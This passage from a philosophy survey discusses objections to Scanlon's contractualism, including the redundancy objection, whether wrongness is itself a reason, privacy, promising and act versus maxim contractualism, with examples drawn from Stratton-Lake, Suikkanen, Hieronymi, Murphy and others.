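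The question, then, is whether injuring a person is more like Maya's fee or more like the dunes. One test is to keep the injury the same and change people's reasons for objecting to it. A boxer who breaks his opponent's nose in the ring may do nothing wrong, but it would be wrong to break the same man's nose in the car park afterwards. A critic can add to the list of basic facts that the man did not consent and that nothing was important enough to justify the punch. If she adds enough facts, her list will presumably always match the contractualist's verdict.

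Even so, we might want to know why consent belongs on the list and the colour of the gloves doesn't. Scanlon can say that by agreeing to fight, the boxer gives up much of his objection to being hit. Similarly, a full list of Maya's payments and earnings is enough to explain her fee, but we need the balance to explain why her wages belong on the list and her choice of plumber doesn't.

The boxing example shows why we might want a higher-order explanation, but it doesn't show that the contractualist one is right. A utilitarian could answer the question about consent differently, perhaps by saying that people suffer less when others hit them only by agreement. Critics of contractualism usually want a higher-order explanation too. If a baby's suffering fully explains why torturing it is wrong, as they assume when they object to Scanlon, then their own theories also add nothing when they say that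 the torture fails to produce the most well-being, or that babies are persons of great value.

Scanlon credits Kamm with the suggestion that if nobody can satisfactorily answer someone's objection to an act, it is plausible to say that the act wrongs *her*, and not merely that it is wrong. This points to a further difference between the neighbour and the dunes. The man who beat up his neighbour owes him an apology. He doesn't owe the same apology to a passer-by, even if she is just as upset by the injuries, and nobody could owe one to the dunes. Scanlon can explain this by saying that the man ignored the neighbour's own reasons for objecting to the beating.

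A defender of Kamm's simple idea could say that persons have a special kind of value, which others must respect in dealing with each of them. But a painting by Vermeer also has great value, and burning it would not wrong the painting. The value of persons would have to give each person grounds for complaint, and it is not obvious how to describe such value without using some of Scanlon's theory.

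## Whether an act's wrongness is a further reason against it

A man who is about to punch his neighbour over a parking space has a reason to stop because the punch will hurt. Scanlon thinks the wrongness of the punch gives him another reason. In 1998 he even said that an act's wrongness is a sufficient reason not to do it, almost whatever else counts in its favour. Critics who make the motivational charge think the injuries already give the man all the reason he needs, and they can think this even if they accept Scanlon's account of what wrongness is.

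Darwall's *But It Would Be Wrong* (2010) quotes a White House tape from March 1973. John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, says that the people caught up in Watergate will cost a million dollars over the next two years, and Nixon answers that he knows where to get it in cash. Suppose Nixon had added "but it would be wrong". He might have meant this as a further reason not to pay, along with the damage to the courts and the risk of blackmail. Or he might have meant only that there were such reasons, without adding another.

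On the second reading, known as a *buck-passing* view, to call an act wrong is to say that there are other reasons against it. Scanlon holds a buck-passing view of goodness but not of wrongness, and in 2003 a series of short articles in the journal *Analysis* discussed whether he should hold one of wrongness too.

### Basic, or resting on reasons

Stratton-Lake (2003), in *Scanlon's contractualism and the redundancy objection*, advised Scanlon to stop treating wrongness as a reason. He begins with two claims about torturing people for fun, that its cruelty makes it wrong and that its wrongness gives us a reason not to do it. Scanlon equates wrongness with unjustifiability, so on his view the cruelty gives people a reason to reject principles that permit torture, and the fact that they could reject those principles gives us a reason not to torture anyone. A critic can accept the first claim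 but deny the second, arguing that the cruelty is our only reason not to torture. Stratton-Lake suggests that Scanlon concede this, because his central idea is about what wrongness is and doesn't require wrongness to give anyone a reason.

McNaughton and Rawling think that contractualism is redundant with or without this change. They first raise a problem of wording. If a principle permits everything it doesn't forbid, a rule against pointless whistling permits torture. People could reasonably reject that rule, but this gives nobody a reason not to torture. A rule against torture also permits murder for hire, and no one could reasonably reject that rule. So if an act is wrong only when people could reasonably reject every principle permitting it, murder for hire is not wrong. Scanlon could reply that, on his definition of a principle, a rule about whistling doesn't cover torture and so doesn't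 permit it. McNaughton and Rawling avoid the problem by saying that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that no one could reasonably reject.

Their main argument is a dilemma, which goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a principle P forbids an act, and that no one could reasonably reject P.
2. Either P is basic, or some reasons R support it.
3. If P is basic, then P itself provides sufficient moral reason not to do the act.
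4. If R supports P, then R is sufficient moral reason not to do the act.
5. In either case, it is redundant to mention that no one could reasonably reject P.

They also give a version about what makes the act wrong, in which either P or R makes it wrong and anyone's power to reject principles contributes nothing.

Scanlon can set aside the possibility that P is basic because he thinks every moral principle depends on the reasons people have for and against it. The argument therefore depends on whether the reasons that support a principle are, by themselves, sufficient reasons for each person to do what it requires.

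McNaughton and Rawling assume that if Scanlon takes Stratton-Lake's advice, he would have to say that "wrong" merely reports that there are sufficient moral reasons against an act. Three statements would then report the same fact: that torture is wrong, that no one could reasonably reject a principle forbidding it, and that there is sufficient moral reason not to do it. They conclude that talk of rejecting principles is just a "prolix" way of talking about reasons not to torture.

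### Stratton-Lake's reply

Stratton-Lake told McNaughton and Rawling in correspondence that he had never asked Scanlon to say this, only to give up the claim that wrongness is a reason. They report this in a footnote and answer that Scanlon cannot do one without the other. They add that they themselves reject both views, so they must think that others can consistently do so. In his published reply, *Scanlon, permissions, and redundancy*, Stratton-Lake still holds that Scanlon remains open to the objection only because he treats wrongness as a reason.

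The position Stratton-Lake describes seems possible. Suppose an inspector finds mice in a restaurant's kitchen and gives it the lowest hygiene rating. Someone who already knows about the mice gains no further reason to eat elsewhere when she hears about the rating. But the rating means that the kitchen falls below a certain standard, not just that there are reasons to eat elsewhere, which could also be true of a spotless but overpriced restaurant. An act's unjustifiability could likewise be a fact about how the act stands in relation to people's objections, without being a further reason against it.

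The charge of prolixity also seems mistaken. Hieronymi points out that a person can go against the balance of reasons when she does her logic homework or cooks her dinner without violating any terms that others could insist on. There may be sufficient reason not to boil the cabbage for an hour, but people could reasonably reject a principle that forbids it. McNaughton and Rawling would say that they were talking about sufficient *moral* reason. But then we need to know which reasons are moral, and Stratton-Lake can use contractualism to explain this. As Suikkanen presents Stratton-Lake's view, the pain of torture is a moral reason against torturing someone because it is also a reason to reject principles that permit torture.

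Stratton-Lake's advice is therefore coherent, but Scanlon would lose a good deal by following it. Scanlon's 2025 paper discusses Elizabeth Anscombe's claim that a law-like conception of ethics becomes empty once people stop believing in a divine lawgiver, and Jeremy Bentham's claim that words like "wrong" have no meaning apart from the principle of utility. He takes both philosophers to be raising the question of acceptance, and he thinks it is a strength of his view that it leaves room for this question and can answer it. If wrongness gave no reason, he could still tell the man at the parking space that the punch will hurt, but he could not explain why it matters that the punch is wrong.

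According to Darwall, Scanlon can pass the buck about goodness without passing it about wrongness. If calling someone estimable means that she has features that merit esteem, then her being estimable isn't a further reason to esteem her. Darwall thinks the concept of wrongness is tied to blame in the same way. So an act's wrongness adds nothing to the reasons for blaming whoever did it without an excuse, but it may add to the reasons for not doing it. On his view, moral obligations are demands that people may legitimately make of one another, and someone who does wrong disrespects others' authority to make them. Nixon would then have had a reason not to pay the money in addition to everything that made paying it wrong.

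### Counting a reason twice

Even if McNaughton and Rawling are right that R is sufficient, wrongness may still give a reason against an act. Suikkanen (2005), in *Contractualist Account of Reasons for Being Moral Defended*, compares the case to drinking orange juice. The fact that the juice is healthy is a reason to drink it, even for someone who always drinks it for the taste and has no idea that it is healthy. Similarly, when an act would hurt someone, the fact that it is unjustifiable can also count against it.

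The comparison with juice is slightly misleading, because the juice's taste and its effect on health are separate benefits, whereas an act is often unjustifiable because it hurts someone. If we count both the pain and the unjustifiability as reasons against the act, we may be counting one thing twice. Similarly, a shopper who saves £5 because a coat has been reduced doesn't have two reasons to buy it, the saving and the price cut. To show that unjustifiability is a separate reason, Scanlon has to find something that matters about it apart from the pain.

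Scanlon thinks he can. When other people accept principles that leave a person's private life to her, they treat it as off limits because of her own reasons for wanting control over it, and she has reason to value this status. Scanlon regards the status as part of the appeal of living with others on terms they could not reject, not as a ground for rejecting principles. If he is right, the reasons for caring about justifiability don't just repeat the reasons in R. A critic might accept this and reply that the man at the parking space doesn't need these further reasons.

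### How her pain becomes his reason

McNaughton and Rawling move quickly from the reasons that support a principle to an agent's reasons for following it. Ridge questions this step in *Contractualism and the new and improved redundancy objection* (2003). He had already defended Scanlon by stressing that the grounds for rejecting a principle must be agent-relative. Here he uses the same point to argue that we need the reason that an act's wrongness provides.

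Suikkanen reconstructs the argument by considering torture from the torturer's side. The torturer has a reason to continue because he enjoys it. His victim's agony gives her a much stronger reason to reject any principle that lets him continue. But he isn't the one in agony, so her pain can't be his reason to stop in the way that it is her reason to object, and Ridge thinks we need to explain how it is a reason for him at all.

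Contractualists can explain this by saying that the torturer has reason to want to be able to justify what he does, and that his victim's objection prevents him from doing so. Suikkanen describes two things at stake for him. If he stops, he acknowledges that his victim can assess reasons for herself and is not an object for his amusement. If he continues, he shows everyone else that he is unwilling to live with them under principles they could all accept, and so cuts himself off from them.

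Thomson's example fits this explanation less well, because a baby cannot assess reasons or demand a justification. Suikkanen replies that we can still consider what can be said against torture from the baby's point of view, that the baby will grow up, and that we can imagine a trustee who asks for a justification on its behalf. This helps to show how someone could reject a principle on the baby's behalf, but it is less helpful in explaining the torturer's reason not to torture. If most of his reason not to torture an adult came from respect for her ability to assess reasons, he would presumably have less reason not to torture a baby, and hardly anyone believes that. In both cases, much of his reason seems to come from the pain itself.

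### A charity and a cinema ticket

Suikkanen further objects to Ridge that everyone may have a reason to reduce suffering, whoever is suffering. We think it rational to donate to organisations that work against torture, even though donors will never meet the people they help. This agent-neutral reason applies to the torturer too, and he is unusually well placed to act on it because he only has to give up his enjoyment. The victim's agony would then give her a reason to reject a principle permitting the torture. It would also give him a reason to stop, simply because it is suffering, without his having to think about justifying himself to her.

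Suppose a man is hurting a woman. If his only reason to stop is that there would then be less suffering in the world, his reason reduces to harm, and her objection only draws his attention to the suffering. But if his reason depends on what she in particular could say against him, it cannot be simply a reason to produce less harm, even though harm is what she objects to. Whether the act's wrongness is a further reason against it therefore depends on how one person's reasons bear on another person.

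Suikkanen's answer to the objection draws on an observation by the philosopher Joshua Gert. It is rational to give money to a charity that reduces torture, but it seems at least as rational to spend the money on seeing a film. If people can rationally choose a film over reducing suffering, the reason to reduce suffering seems too weak to explain why a torturer must stop. Suikkanen tentatively suggests that the act's wrongness may have to provide a further reason.

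The comparison isn't quite fair, because one donation makes a small and uncertain difference, whereas the torturer can end someone's agony at once. To make the cases more alike, we could suppose that the price of a ticket would certainly spare a stranger an hour of torture. Going to the film then seems much less reasonable. But Scanlon's Rescue Principle implies that going would also be wrong, so we can't tell whether we are reacting to the suffering alone or partly to the wrongness of ignoring it.

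It may also be misleading to call the reason to reduce suffering weak, since it can justify a very large sacrifice. A woman who gives away her savings to free strangers from torture isn't being irrational, as she would be if she gave them away to spare the strangers a mild headache. The reason still seems to leave her free to go to the cinema instead, whereas the torturer isn't free to continue. Perhaps we need to explain why his reason to stop *requires* him to, rather than how strong it is. Unjustifiability might explain this, since the victim can reasonably insist that he stop.

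Now suppose that the torturer sends a charity enough money to free two prisoners from torture abroad, and then tortures one man at home for an evening. If the only reason he had were to reduce suffering, he would have responded to it better than someone who spent the evening at the cinema and gave nothing. Yet he seems to have ignored the main reason he had, which concerned what *he* was doing to *this* man. It's hard to see how that reason could be agent-neutral.

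A critic can accept this without accepting contractualism by saying that each of us has a strong agent-relative reason not to inflict pain, and that nothing further explains it. This would still be a problem for Scanlon, because the pain would count directly against the torture and unjustifiability would again seem redundant. But the critic could no longer claim that the reason is just to make things less bad. She would also have to explain why the reason normally lapses when a patient agrees to a painful operation, as we should expect if it depended on what the patient could object to.

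So Ridge's argument does more to show that the torturer's reason isn't purely agent-neutral than to show that it comes from justifiability. Suikkanen sympathises with the argument but prefers to rely on acts such as drunk driving, which often cause no pain.

### Scanlon's re-examination

Scanlon returned to the subject in a 2007 essay, "Wrongness and Reasons: A Re-examination", later reprinted in *Morality and Responsibility*. He did not take Stratton-Lake's advice, but he made two points that make his position less vulnerable to the motivational charge. Hieronymi discusses both points.

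Scanlon says that "wrong", in its most minimal sense, expresses the idea that something mustn't be done. This sense leaves open why it mustn't, so people can share it even if some of them have divine commands in mind and others have suffering. The distinction between this sense and the reasons behind it suggests a compromise. Someone who says only that an act mustn't be done seems to be passing the buck, because she is telling us that there are decisive reasons against it without adding another. If she says that the act is unjustifiable to the people it affects, she is telling us more, and may be giving a reason.

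Scanlon also says that good people will most often not have an act's wrongness in mind, and that it may serve only as a "backstop". A woman might phone her elderly father on Sundays because she is fond of him and he is lonely. If he has been rude to her and she doesn't feel like phoning one Sunday, it may then matter that she couldn't justify dropping him without a word. On this view, the wrongness of dropping him gives her a reason to phone every week, but she seldom has to rely on it. This idea, which was not wholly new, makes clear that Scanlon isn't describing what should be foremost in anyone's mind.

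Hieronymi compares the reason that wrongness provides with the reason to avoid rudeness. Suppose the feature common to all breaches of etiquette is that they upset conventional social expectations. That is a minor matter, but a particular breach can be serious, for example when failing to thank someone shows real ingratitude. The reason to avoid rudeness as such is then much less important than the reason to avoid that particular rude act. Hieronymi thinks wrongness can work like this in horrible cases. The most important reason against torturing a baby may be the baby's agony, although the act's wrongness is also a reason and would normally be enough to settle the matter.

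This is a sensible account of Thomson's example, but it concedes that if the agony is also sufficient, the torturer would have decisive reason to stop even if contractualism were false. Hieronymi replies that justifiability would still supply a distinctive reason, because a wrongdoer denies someone standing to help determine the terms on which people live together, as well as neglecting her interests.

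### How justifiability affects other reasons

Some critics think contractualism is what A. J. Julius calls "non-productive", meaning that claims about which principles people must accept never change what anyone has most reason to do. Hieronymi doubts this, because thinking about general principles as well as the act at hand may well change our verdict.

An act's wrongness may also change which considerations we count as reasons. Hieronymi notes that, for Scanlon, friendship and moral principles help to shape each other. People could reject principles that left no room for special attention to friends, so contractualism doesn't require us to be impartial in everything we do. Suikkanen recounts an example of Scanlon's that illustrates how morality shapes friendship, in which a friend would steal a kidney for us if we needed one. Most of us would find this unnerving, because she doesn't seem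 to value people as such and presumably values us only because she happens to like us. If she asks us to steal a kidney for her, we don't regard her request as much of a reason at all, let alone one that the owner's objections only narrowly outweigh.

The motivational charge depends on treating reasons like weights on a scale and asking how much wrongness adds to the weight of the pain. But if concern for justifiability also affects which considerations count as reasons, it can influence a decision without being a further reason. A critic could say that the owner's need for his kidney is enough to stop the friend's need from counting. But the owner would need his kidney just as much if he had agreed to donate it, and then the friend's need would count for a great deal.

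Sometimes the reasons for doing a wrong act keep all their force. Suikkanen discusses Marcia Baron's example of a parent who could pull strings to have a seriously ill child treated sooner, avoiding a dangerously long waiting list. Other families could reject a principle that allows this, because it is unfair to them, but the parent still has a reason to do it, unlike in the case of the request for a stolen kidney. Baron says that we expect parents to want very badly to pull strings, and would think less of someone who ruled it out at once. Suikkanen adds that we would also think less of a parent who did it without noticing that it was wrong.

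He allows that the child's needs might outweigh the wrongness, in which case others could resent what the parent did and still find it reasonable. This fits Scanlon's "almost". But the case gives only limited support to the view that wrongness is a *further* reason. The parent may hesitate because other children will wait longer and may die, and a critic will say that this is harm. To separate wrongness from harm, we could suppose that the family who would lose their place never finds out, and that their child recovers just as well a week later. Many parents would probably still feel that they had taken something that wasn't theirs, though some would feel only relief.

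### Whether other theories can use the same reason

One could agree that unjustifiability is a reason against an act and still deny that it is what wrongness consists in. Thomson might say that torturing a baby is wrong because of what it does to the baby, that it is *therefore* unjustifiable to others, and that its unjustifiability is a further reason to avoid it. She would then have the part of contractualism that people find appealing without accepting its account of wrongness. Hieronymi calls someone who attempts this a "hijacker".

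Hieronymi argues that this is harder than it looks, because we don't owe it to one another to meet every important standard. A pianist who plays badly may upset a listener who cares deeply about music, but she doesn't wrong him. Hieronymi also imagines a believer who thinks that lying is wrong because God forbids it. Even if God forbids it and the believer owes God obedience, it isn't clear why she would owe that obedience to her neighbours too. They could reasonably reject a principle that made her answerable to them for her piety. If they objected that her lies harm them, they would be appealing to the harm and not to God's command.

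A utilitarian faces the same difficulty. She would have to show that people owe it to one another to produce the most well-being, and anyone very heavily burdened by such a principle might reject it. Respect for persons is a more promising standard, because it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably reject it. Hieronymi leaves open whether a theory based on respect would differ from Scanlon's. That depends on whether respecting people involves more than giving each of them an equal say in the terms on which they live together.

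Her argument shows that a theory can't use this reason just by declaring certain acts wrong, but it doesn't show that only Scanlon's theory can use it. If torturing babies is wrong because of what it does to them, nobody could reasonably reject a principle against it, and Thomson can point this out as easily as Scanlon.

### Responding to the pain itself

Bernard Williams suspected that people who act on contractualist reasons have "one thought too many". Suikkanen illustrates the worry with a case from Michael Stocker. Harry is ill and depressed in hospital, and his friend wants to visit but is afraid of hospitals. In Suikkanen's version, the friend weighs his fear against Harry's depression and might well have stayed at home had he not realised that he couldn't justify this to Harry. The friend then sets off in good spirits, but Harry complains that he came because he owed a justification,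 not because Harry needed cheering up.

Rahul Kumar's solution, as Suikkanen describes it, is to include the motive in the act. On this view, morality requires going to cheer up a friend *out of friendship*, so a visit made from duty alone would be a different act. Suikkanen rejects this because people can do the same thing from different motives. He argues instead that we can't choose which of our reasons to act on. The visitor knows that his friend Harry is depressed and that he owes Harry a justification, and he couldn't go for one of these reasons while forgetting the other.

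That may be true, but Harry could still ask whether his friend would have come without the second thought. If not, Harry has some cause to be disappointed. He also has some cause to be grateful, since his friend was frightened and came anyway, so Scanlon's backstop seems to have served its purpose.

A friend with no fear of hospitals might have gone simply because Harry was miserable, and it would be strange to say he did anything wrong. Scanlon doesn't say that he did. Hieronymi explains that Scanlon has come to think that whether an act is permissible depends on the principles it violates, not on whether the agent felt respect or ill will.

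Paletta helps to show what such a person could be missing by distinguishing three ways of helping someone in pain. I might help because your pain makes me uncomfortable. I might help because I think you need it, whatever your aims are, treating you clinically or like a child. Or I might help because you ask me to, treating you as someone who can make demands on me. Someone who responded only to pain could help in the first two ways but not the third. If Harry had refused a painful treatment that would leave him more comfortable overall, she might see no reason against having the doctors give it to him while he slept.

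A critic could reply that a decent person cares directly about Harry's wishes as well as his pain, and doesn't need to think about justifying herself. I suspect many kind people are like this. But the more of Harry's reasons she takes into account, and the more she treats them as his to raise, the harder it is to distinguish her concern from the one Scanlon describes. The difference would be much clearer if she cared only about suffering. If she broke Harry's arm in a temper, she would be sorry that it hurt and would fetch him a painkiller, but once the pain stopped she might not understand why he was still upset with her.

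## Wrong acts that harm no one, and the role of general principles

Suikkanen thinks that people's reasons for rejecting a principle don't always count against each act it permits. Critics who think unjustifiability adds nothing assume that these reasons always do. In a case of torture, for example, the prisoner's agony is a reason to reject any principle permitting torture and also a reason for the torturer to stop. But suppose a man drives home drunk without hitting anything. People have strong reason to reject a principle permitting drunk driving, because drunk drivers would injure many of them. This drive injured nobody, so Suikkanen concludes that its wrongness has to supply the reason not to do it.

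Suikkanen says the same about failed attempts at murder. If a gunman has a reason not to shoot that doesn't depend on his hitting anyone, he also has that reason when he hits his target. Suikkanen therefore thinks that the reason wrongness provides is present in the great majority of wrong acts, not only in the harmless ones.

### Taking away the risk

But the drunk driver didn't know he would get home safely. He risked killing someone, and that was a reason not to drive whether or not he killed anyone. The same goes for the gunman. To work out the *expected harm* of an act, we multiply each harm it might cause by its probability and add up the results. Both acts have a high expected harm. If the man instead drives drunk around an empty airfield he owns, it's no longer clear that he wrongs anyone. So neither example counts much against the redundancy objection.

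Invasions of privacy are harder for the critics to explain. *Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) gives the example of someone who secretly reads a stranger's hidden diary and finds only a record of each day's weather. In another example, from the philosopher David Owens, someone crosses a sleeping person's lawn in soft shoes and leaves no mark. Nobody is worse off, but the diarist and the owner of the lawn both seem to have a complaint.

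Expected harm can also explain why these acts are wrong. The person who read the diary couldn't have known beforehand that it contained nothing embarrassing, and the trespasser might have woken someone. But we can change the diary case to remove almost all of the risk. Suppose a decorator finds the diary hidden behind a wardrobe, and a colleague who has already looked tells him that it contains only weather records. The decorator doesn't know whose it is, but he likes weather records, so he reads it all and puts it back exactly as he found it. He enjoys reading it, and doing so is much less likely to hurt anyone than his drive home that evening. If only expected harm and benefit mattered, he would have done nothing wrong. Yet most people would probably think he shouldn't have read it, though not that he did anything terrible.

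A utilitarian could deny that the decorator did wrong, which isn't absurd in such a minor case. She might add that our disapproval is a useful habit, since people who read other people's diaries often underestimate the harm. Another critic could say that he did harm the diarist, because she had an interest in deciding who reads her diary and he set that interest back without her noticing. But the visitors' book in a mountain hut might also contain nothing but weather, and anyone is allowed to read it. A walker who wrote in it might hate the thought of strangers reading her entry, but she would have no complaint against them. To explain why the diarist has a complaint and the walker doesn't, we need to say what people are entitled to keep to themselves, and we can't work that out from the amount of harm.

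### Security and established practices

Scanlon can explain it by appealing to what he calls, after the utilitarian philosopher John Stuart Mill, *security*. People have reason to want others not to pry into their private lives, and to want justified confidence that others won't. They can have this confidence if others generally accept principles against prying. If people instead accepted a principle that let anyone read a diary when he was sure it would do no harm, the diarist's privacy would depend on other people's guesses about what would embarrass her. She has reason to reject that principle, even though the decorator guessed correctly.

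Mill accused Bentham of thinking that an act's rightness depends only on its own consequences, or on what would happen if people generally acted that way. Scanlon takes Mill to mean that this view leaves out security.

Burdens can also add up within one person's life. Parfit observes that an act of pollution may seem trivial if it shortens other people's lives by less than a minute. But a million acts that each took a minute from the same person's life would take nearly two years. Scanlon can count that as one person's loss, without adding together the losses of different people. Sacrifices also add up for the people who have to make them, as they do for the man who lives near the pond.

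Scanlon now thinks he overlooked that one person's pollution usually does no noticeable harm, so if it is wrong, that is typically because it violates a norm people have established to prevent the harm that pollution does. His *Principle of Established Practices* covers such cases. Suppose people need some practice to avoid a result that each of them has strong reason not to want, and they widely accept one that is neither unfair nor needlessly burdensome. Under the principle, it is then wrong not to comply with that practice.

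He also applies this principle to privacy. People have reason to want privacy whatever their customs are, but they need some custom to settle what others may look at, and different customs can protect privacy in different ways. Ours protects hidden diaries but not visitors' books. According to Scanlon, an invasion of privacy can be wrong because it violates such a custom, even if it has no other objectionable consequences.

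If people need a norm but have not established one, Scanlon thinks it isn't enough to quietly act as if it existed. A factory owner who secretly stops dumping waste in a river that everyone else pollutes does very little for the people downstream. They could reject a principle that required nothing more of him. He should make some effort to get a norm established, perhaps by saying publicly that he thinks one is needed and that he will comply with it.

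### Ben's promise to Ann

With promises, judging the single act can give a very different result from judging the principle. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

Ben has promised to help Ann move house on Saturday. That morning his neighbour Carla asks him to help at her market stall instead. Ann would lose 10 units of well-being if Ben let her down, and Carla would gain 12 if he helped her. If we look only at this act, Ben does slightly more good by breaking his promise.

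A *loose* principle permits people to break a promise whenever someone else would gain more than the promisee would lose. A *firm* principle requires people to keep their promises unless someone is in serious need. Suppose that each person receives twenty promises a year. Under the loose principle, others break five of them in circumstances like Ann's, and each person also receives five favours like Carla's. Suppose also that being able to plan around a promise is worth 4 units under the firm principle but only 1 under the loose principle, because any promise might be broken.

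| Effect on one person over a year | Loose principle | Firm principle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promises that others break to her | −50 | 0 |
| Favours from people who break promises to others | +60 | 0 |
| Being able to plan | +20 | +80 |
| Total | +30 | +80 |

Ann can reject the loose principle because it would leave her 50 units a year worse off. Carla can object that the firm principle denies her a favour worth 12, but she relies on promises too, and over the year the firm principle is better for her as well. Each total covers only one person's gains and losses, so the argument doesn't involve adding up the interests of different people.

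Ross would treat Ben's decision as a conflict between a duty to keep promises and a duty to help others, and ask which is weightier on this occasion. Scanlon thinks it is more informative to ask which exceptions a principle about promises should contain, and how far each would impair people's ability to rely on promises. This seems to be an improvement in Ben's case, because the loose principle would be better by 10 units if we left out the value of being able to plan, and we would leave that value out if we considered only what happens to Ann and Carla on Saturday.

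### Why rules may collapse into single acts

A rule utilitarian judges acts by the rules that would produce the most well-being if people followed them, so she too will choose the firm principle. But suppose that if Ben doesn't turn up, Ann will assume that his van has broken down, and nobody will trust promises any less. Breaking the promise then produces 2 extra units of well-being without affecting anyone's ability to plan. The rule utilitarian chose the firm principle because it promotes well-being, but here Ben would promote well-being better by violating it, so it is hard to see what reason she could give him to comply. If there is no reason to follow a rule whenever breaking it would do more good, rule utilitarianism collapses into the view that each act should produce the most well-being.

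The same argument could be made against contractualism, since Scanlon also defends the firm principle by describing what people's lives would be like under it. He replies that Ann's loss on Saturday isn't her only reason to object, because the question is whether she could reject a principle that permits breaches like Ben's, including undiscovered ones. If people followed such a principle, Ann could never tell whether a friend who failed to turn up had broken down or had found something slightly better to do. Contractualism would reduce to judging each act by its own effects only if reasons of security had no weight, and Scanlon agrees with Mill that they are particularly strong.

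The rule utilitarian can agree that allowing undetected breaches would be a bad general policy. But she values the firm principle as a means to well-being, and Ben can sometimes promote well-being better without following it. Scanlon denies that principles are merely an indirect way of promoting good effects. Suppose that Ben could get five other people to keep their promises by breaking his promise to Ann. More promises would be kept, but Ann would still have her complaint against Ben.

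*Generic Moral Grounding* argues that theories like Scanlon's face a dilemma. If the considerations that support a principle are present in every case it covers, the principle may be redundant, because it just summarises them. If they are present in only some cases, we need to know why the principle applies to the others. Scanlon discusses a mother who promises her daughter a sewing machine. The daughter doesn't want it but says nothing, to spare her mother's feelings. Most people who receive promises want assurance, but that doesn't show that the mother owes assurance to a daughter who doesn't want it, just as most days in Philadelphia being sunny doesn't show that they all are.

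Scanlon's answer was that once the mother learns the truth, the daughter can't insist on the machine. *Generic Moral Grounding* rejects this. If an aunt tells the mother that the daughter doesn't want the machine, the aunt may be wrong, or the daughter may have changed her mind, and only the daughter can release her mother from the promise. The paper proposes that everyone who receives a promise has a *generic interest* in it. The daughter would be no better off with a sewing machine, but she has an interest in being free to start caring about the promise if she chooses, as people who receive promises typically do.

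This explains why the mother is bound, but it appeals to something present in every case, which brings back the threat of redundancy. The paper does little to remove that threat. Someone who wanted to do without unjustifiability could now say that breaking the promise is wrong because it sets back the daughter's generic interest. But they could hardly say that it is wrong because of the harm it does, since the daughter's life goes just as well without the sewing machine. And to know that the daughter has this interest, we have to think about what people in her position generally want from promises.

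### Murphy against moral legislation

The planning value in the table also raises a problem for Scanlon, because people would lose it only if they generally accepted the loose principle, and Ben's breach won't cause that. The legal philosopher Liam Murphy, in *Nonlegislative Justification*, thinks the effects of general acceptance are irrelevant to whether an act is wrong. Legislators may consider what will happen if everyone follows a rule, because they can enact it and expect most people to comply, but moral philosophers can't enact anything. Suppose I work out the best possible zoning code for New York, and it is stricter than the real one. Murphy says it would be mad to tell my neighbours that the legal changes they are making to their house are morally prohibited.

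He makes a similar point about promises. If people generally kept their promises, they would have new opportunities to cooperate, but one broken promise wouldn't take those opportunities away. If these benefits were the only reason to keep promises, nobody would have a reason to keep one in a world where people generally didn't.

Murphy still favors Scanlon's idea that we should be able to justify our actions to the people they affect, but he wants to apply it with principles for "cases like this in circumstances like these" rather than principles for everyone to live by. Suppose a man invites someone to rely on what he says he will do, and she does. She can object if he walks away and leaves her with the losses. Preventing them may be inconvenient for him, but he didn't have to invite her reliance. We can compare her losses with his inconvenience without imagining a world in which everyone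 follows the same principle. Murphy also lets people object that a principle's burdens would add up over their own lives, because anyone who accepts a principle for one case should be ready to follow it in later cases of the same kind.

Scanlon's 2025 paper partly meets the objection. His Principle of Established Practices applies only to practices that people already follow. He and Murphy also agree that it makes sense to ask "What if everyone did that?" of a child who wants to throw litter onto clean streets, but not where everyone already does. People have reason to object to acts such as lying and assault whatever the local customs. For these acts, Scanlon says that our reason for wanting a particular person to accept a principle doesn't depend on how many others accept it. Ann has reason to want Ben not to break his promises for slightly better causes even, and perhaps especially, if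 nobody else she knows is reliable.

The diary case is harder to reconcile with Murphy's view. The decorator violated an actual practice, but Murphy denies that a practice's rules are morally binding just because the practice is good. Scanlon argues that people have reason to reject a principle permitting violations of a practice they need. Since one undetected violation leaves the practice intact, he again seems to rely on what would happen if people generally acted on the permission. So the diary case is the hardest to explain by expected harm, and it is also one where Scanlon most needs the general principles that Murphy rejects.

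### Judging acts or policies directly

*Maxim and Principle Contractualism* (Salomon 2024) presents a more extreme case against general principles. In Vindictive World, poverty would end if everyone who could afford it gave to charity. Hardly anyone gives, and the people who run the charities resent this so much that they do more harm than good with the donations. The poor could still reject any principle that lets the well-off keep their money, because general giving would end poverty. So contractualism seems to require each well-off person to make a harmful donation. Salomon argues that adding an exception for places where giving isn't customary wouldn't help, because the poor would have reason to prefer the principle without it.

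Scanlon's remarks about missing norms suggest a better answer, which is that the well-off should try to make giving customary and needn't donate to vindictive charities in the meantime. This seems sensible, but it makes people's duties depend much more on what others are actually doing, as Murphy recommends.

Sheinman (2011), in *Act and Principle Contractualism*, considers a simpler theory called *act contractualism*, on which an act is obligatory when nobody could reasonably reject its performance, and we don't need to ask about principles first. He argues that it fits the basic idea of contractualism better. If what matters is that nobody can reasonably reject what we do, following a principle that nobody could reject may not be enough, since someone may still have good reason to object to the act itself. A possible objection is that we can't do without principles, because giving reasons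 for an act already involves appealing to something general. Bourguignon's *On the possibility of act contractualism* (2024) accepts that talk about reasons may involve principles but argues that we can still judge acts directly. It adds that doing so leads to different verdicts from the rule-based view.

Ben's promise may be an example. If we compare only Ann's loss of 10 with Carla's loss of 12, Carla has the stronger objection, and Ben should help her. An act contractualist could try to change the result by counting Ann's wish for assurance as a further reason, but it isn't clear how much weight that wish should have on a single Saturday.

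Salomon thinks that act contractualism goes wrong because it evaluates each occasion separately. It would forbid someone to spend twenty dollars on a film whenever a charity could use the money to feed a hungry person. Together, these demands would leave her little control over her life, even though no single donation would.

Salomon also describes someone who misses a coffee date with a friend to attend a talk. The friend had planned to work in the café anyway and isn't upset. Missing the date still seems wrong, which Salomon explains by saying that the friend might come to feel worthless if it happened repeatedly. He doesn't think it is a broken promise, because a timely warning would have been enough to cancel the date, whereas we can't cancel a promise just by saying we won't keep it.

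Under his alternative, *maxim contractualism*, we ask whether people could reasonably reject the policies that an agent might be acting on, given what would happen if that agent followed them over time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ben makes Ann four promises a year. If he adopts the loose principle as his own policy, he breaks one of them, and she loses 10. The value to her of being able to plan around each promise also falls from 4 to 1, so she loses another 12 across the four. Her total loss is 22, while the person he helps gains only 12, so Ann has the stronger objection to Ben's policy, whatever other people do. If she never discovers the policy, she will go on planning as before, but her confidence in him will be misplaced, and Scanlon thinks people have reason to want confidence that is justified.

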